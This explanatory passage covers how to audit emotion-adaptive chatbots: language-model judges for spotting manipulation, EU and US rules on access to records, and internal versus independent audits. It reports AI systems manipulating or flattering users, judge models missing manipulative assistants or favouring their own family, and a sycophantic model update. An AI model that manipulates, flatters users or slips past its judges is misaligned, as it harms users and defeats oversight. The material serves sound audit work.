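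Auditors usually give thousands of transcripts to a language model to score, and the hardest failure to spot is when that model can't tell empathy from pressure. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companionship, argues that a single warmth score mixes tone with substance and rewards sycophancy. A judge can also mistake harmless behavior for manipulation. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was instructed to respect users' autonomy, its *CogManip* scores for vagueness and holding back rose, which Yue and colleagues think may reflect caution more than manipulation.

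The answer format also affects how many manipulative assistants a judge model detects. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, tested whether language models could identify assistants that had been instructed to manipulate. Judges that answered yes or no missed 73% of them, while judges that gave a score from 0 to 10 missed 20% once the researchers chose the best cut-off. Assistants that planned their approach got lower manipulation scores, yet simulated users gave in to them more often. A judge may also favour models from its own family. In *DarkBench*, the Gemini judge rated Gemini models as less biased towards their own brand than the other two judges did. Judges also cannot replace human participants, since Shen and colleagues found that models underestimate how much people's beliefs change.

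The auditor can test the judge on replies she already knows to be manipulative or not. "That sounds frightening. Your card is now blocked" expresses empathy, while "That sounds frightening. Most people in your position feel safer with our insurance" uses the same sympathy to sell. A judge that gives both replies the same score has failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) checked its own test material in a similar way, by having human coders label 150 chatbot messages, 51 of which contained a scripted dark pattern. Akbulut and colleagues compared their judge with 5,401 human annotations, but only for policy conversations, so they didn't use the judge to count tactics in finance or health.

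### Who can demand access

The AI Act lists emotion recognition systems as high-risk, but the resulting duties apply only from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. Providers will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor their systems after sale. They will also have to state in their technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise for, which is what an auditor most needs to know. Deployers such as the bank will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

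Market surveillance authorities will be able to demand the documentation and the training and test data. If those aren't enough to assess whether the system complies, they will also be able to ask for the source code. Until these powers take effect, they can still investigate suspected breaches of the ban on harmful manipulation and of the duty to give notice.

These duties don't cover a chat system that infers emotion only from words, unless another high-risk category applies to it. They apply to a system put on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. The Act also gives outside researchers no general right to see the documentation.

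The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives researchers a separate route to data. Since 29 October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests and study a systemic risk, such as harm to users' wellbeing. A national regulator decides on each request, and the platform can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security.

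This route wouldn't apply to the bank. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission has designated it as a very large platform or search engine, or perhaps if it is part of such a service. The route may give researchers the results of past product experiments, but it doesn't let them switch off a feature or assign users to groups.

The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, without first accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The answers would come close to the records an auditor would request, but the public may see only a summary of them. These powers generally don't extend to banks, which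 have their own regulators.

When the FTC suspects a violation, it can demand documents and testimony, and its settlements can require outside assessments. Its 2019 privacy settlement with Facebook, for example, requires an independent assessor to review the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

### Internal and independent audits

Only the company, or an outsider it gives access to, can carry out the whole procedure. An internal team can read the tuning records, switch off the emotion signal, withhold adaptation from a group of customers and test a version before anyone uses it. Akbulut and colleagues, who work for Google DeepMind, tested Google's own model with 10,101 people, and few outside groups could recruit that many.

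But an internal team answers to managers who may want to release the product. OpenAI, for example, released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. A company can also choose which outcomes to measure and which results to publish.

Independent auditors can publish findings a company would prefer to keep quiet and compare the company with its rivals. Their main weakness is limited access. Kran and colleagues couldn't systematically test chatbot products as people use them, because companies keep their system prompts private. Outsiders can still run paired tests through ordinary accounts, but they may not be able to trace the cause of any difference they find. An auditor whom the company pays also has a reason to please it.

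Independent repetition catches mistakes as well as bias. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments by Wu and colleagues on twelve models. It found three implementation faults that can go unnoticed because the original paper's description doesn't rule them out. It also found that a user request of about 30 tokens removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, except where the product was harmful. If so few words can change the result, auditors need to publish their exact prompts and code.

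The AI Act will require an outside assessment of some emotion recognition systems. A provider that fully applies the relevant official technical standards can assess its own system or use an outside body. If those standards don't exist, or the provider applies them only in part, it must use an outside body.

The most practical arrangement for the bank is to split the work between its own team, which runs the full procedure, and an independent auditor. The auditor approves the permitted purposes and the main outcome before anyone sees results, then repeats a random share of the paired tests through customer accounts that the bank can't identify. If the bank reports equal offers for sad and neutral customers but the auditor finds a gap larger than chance would explain, the bank may have tested a different version from the one its customers use.
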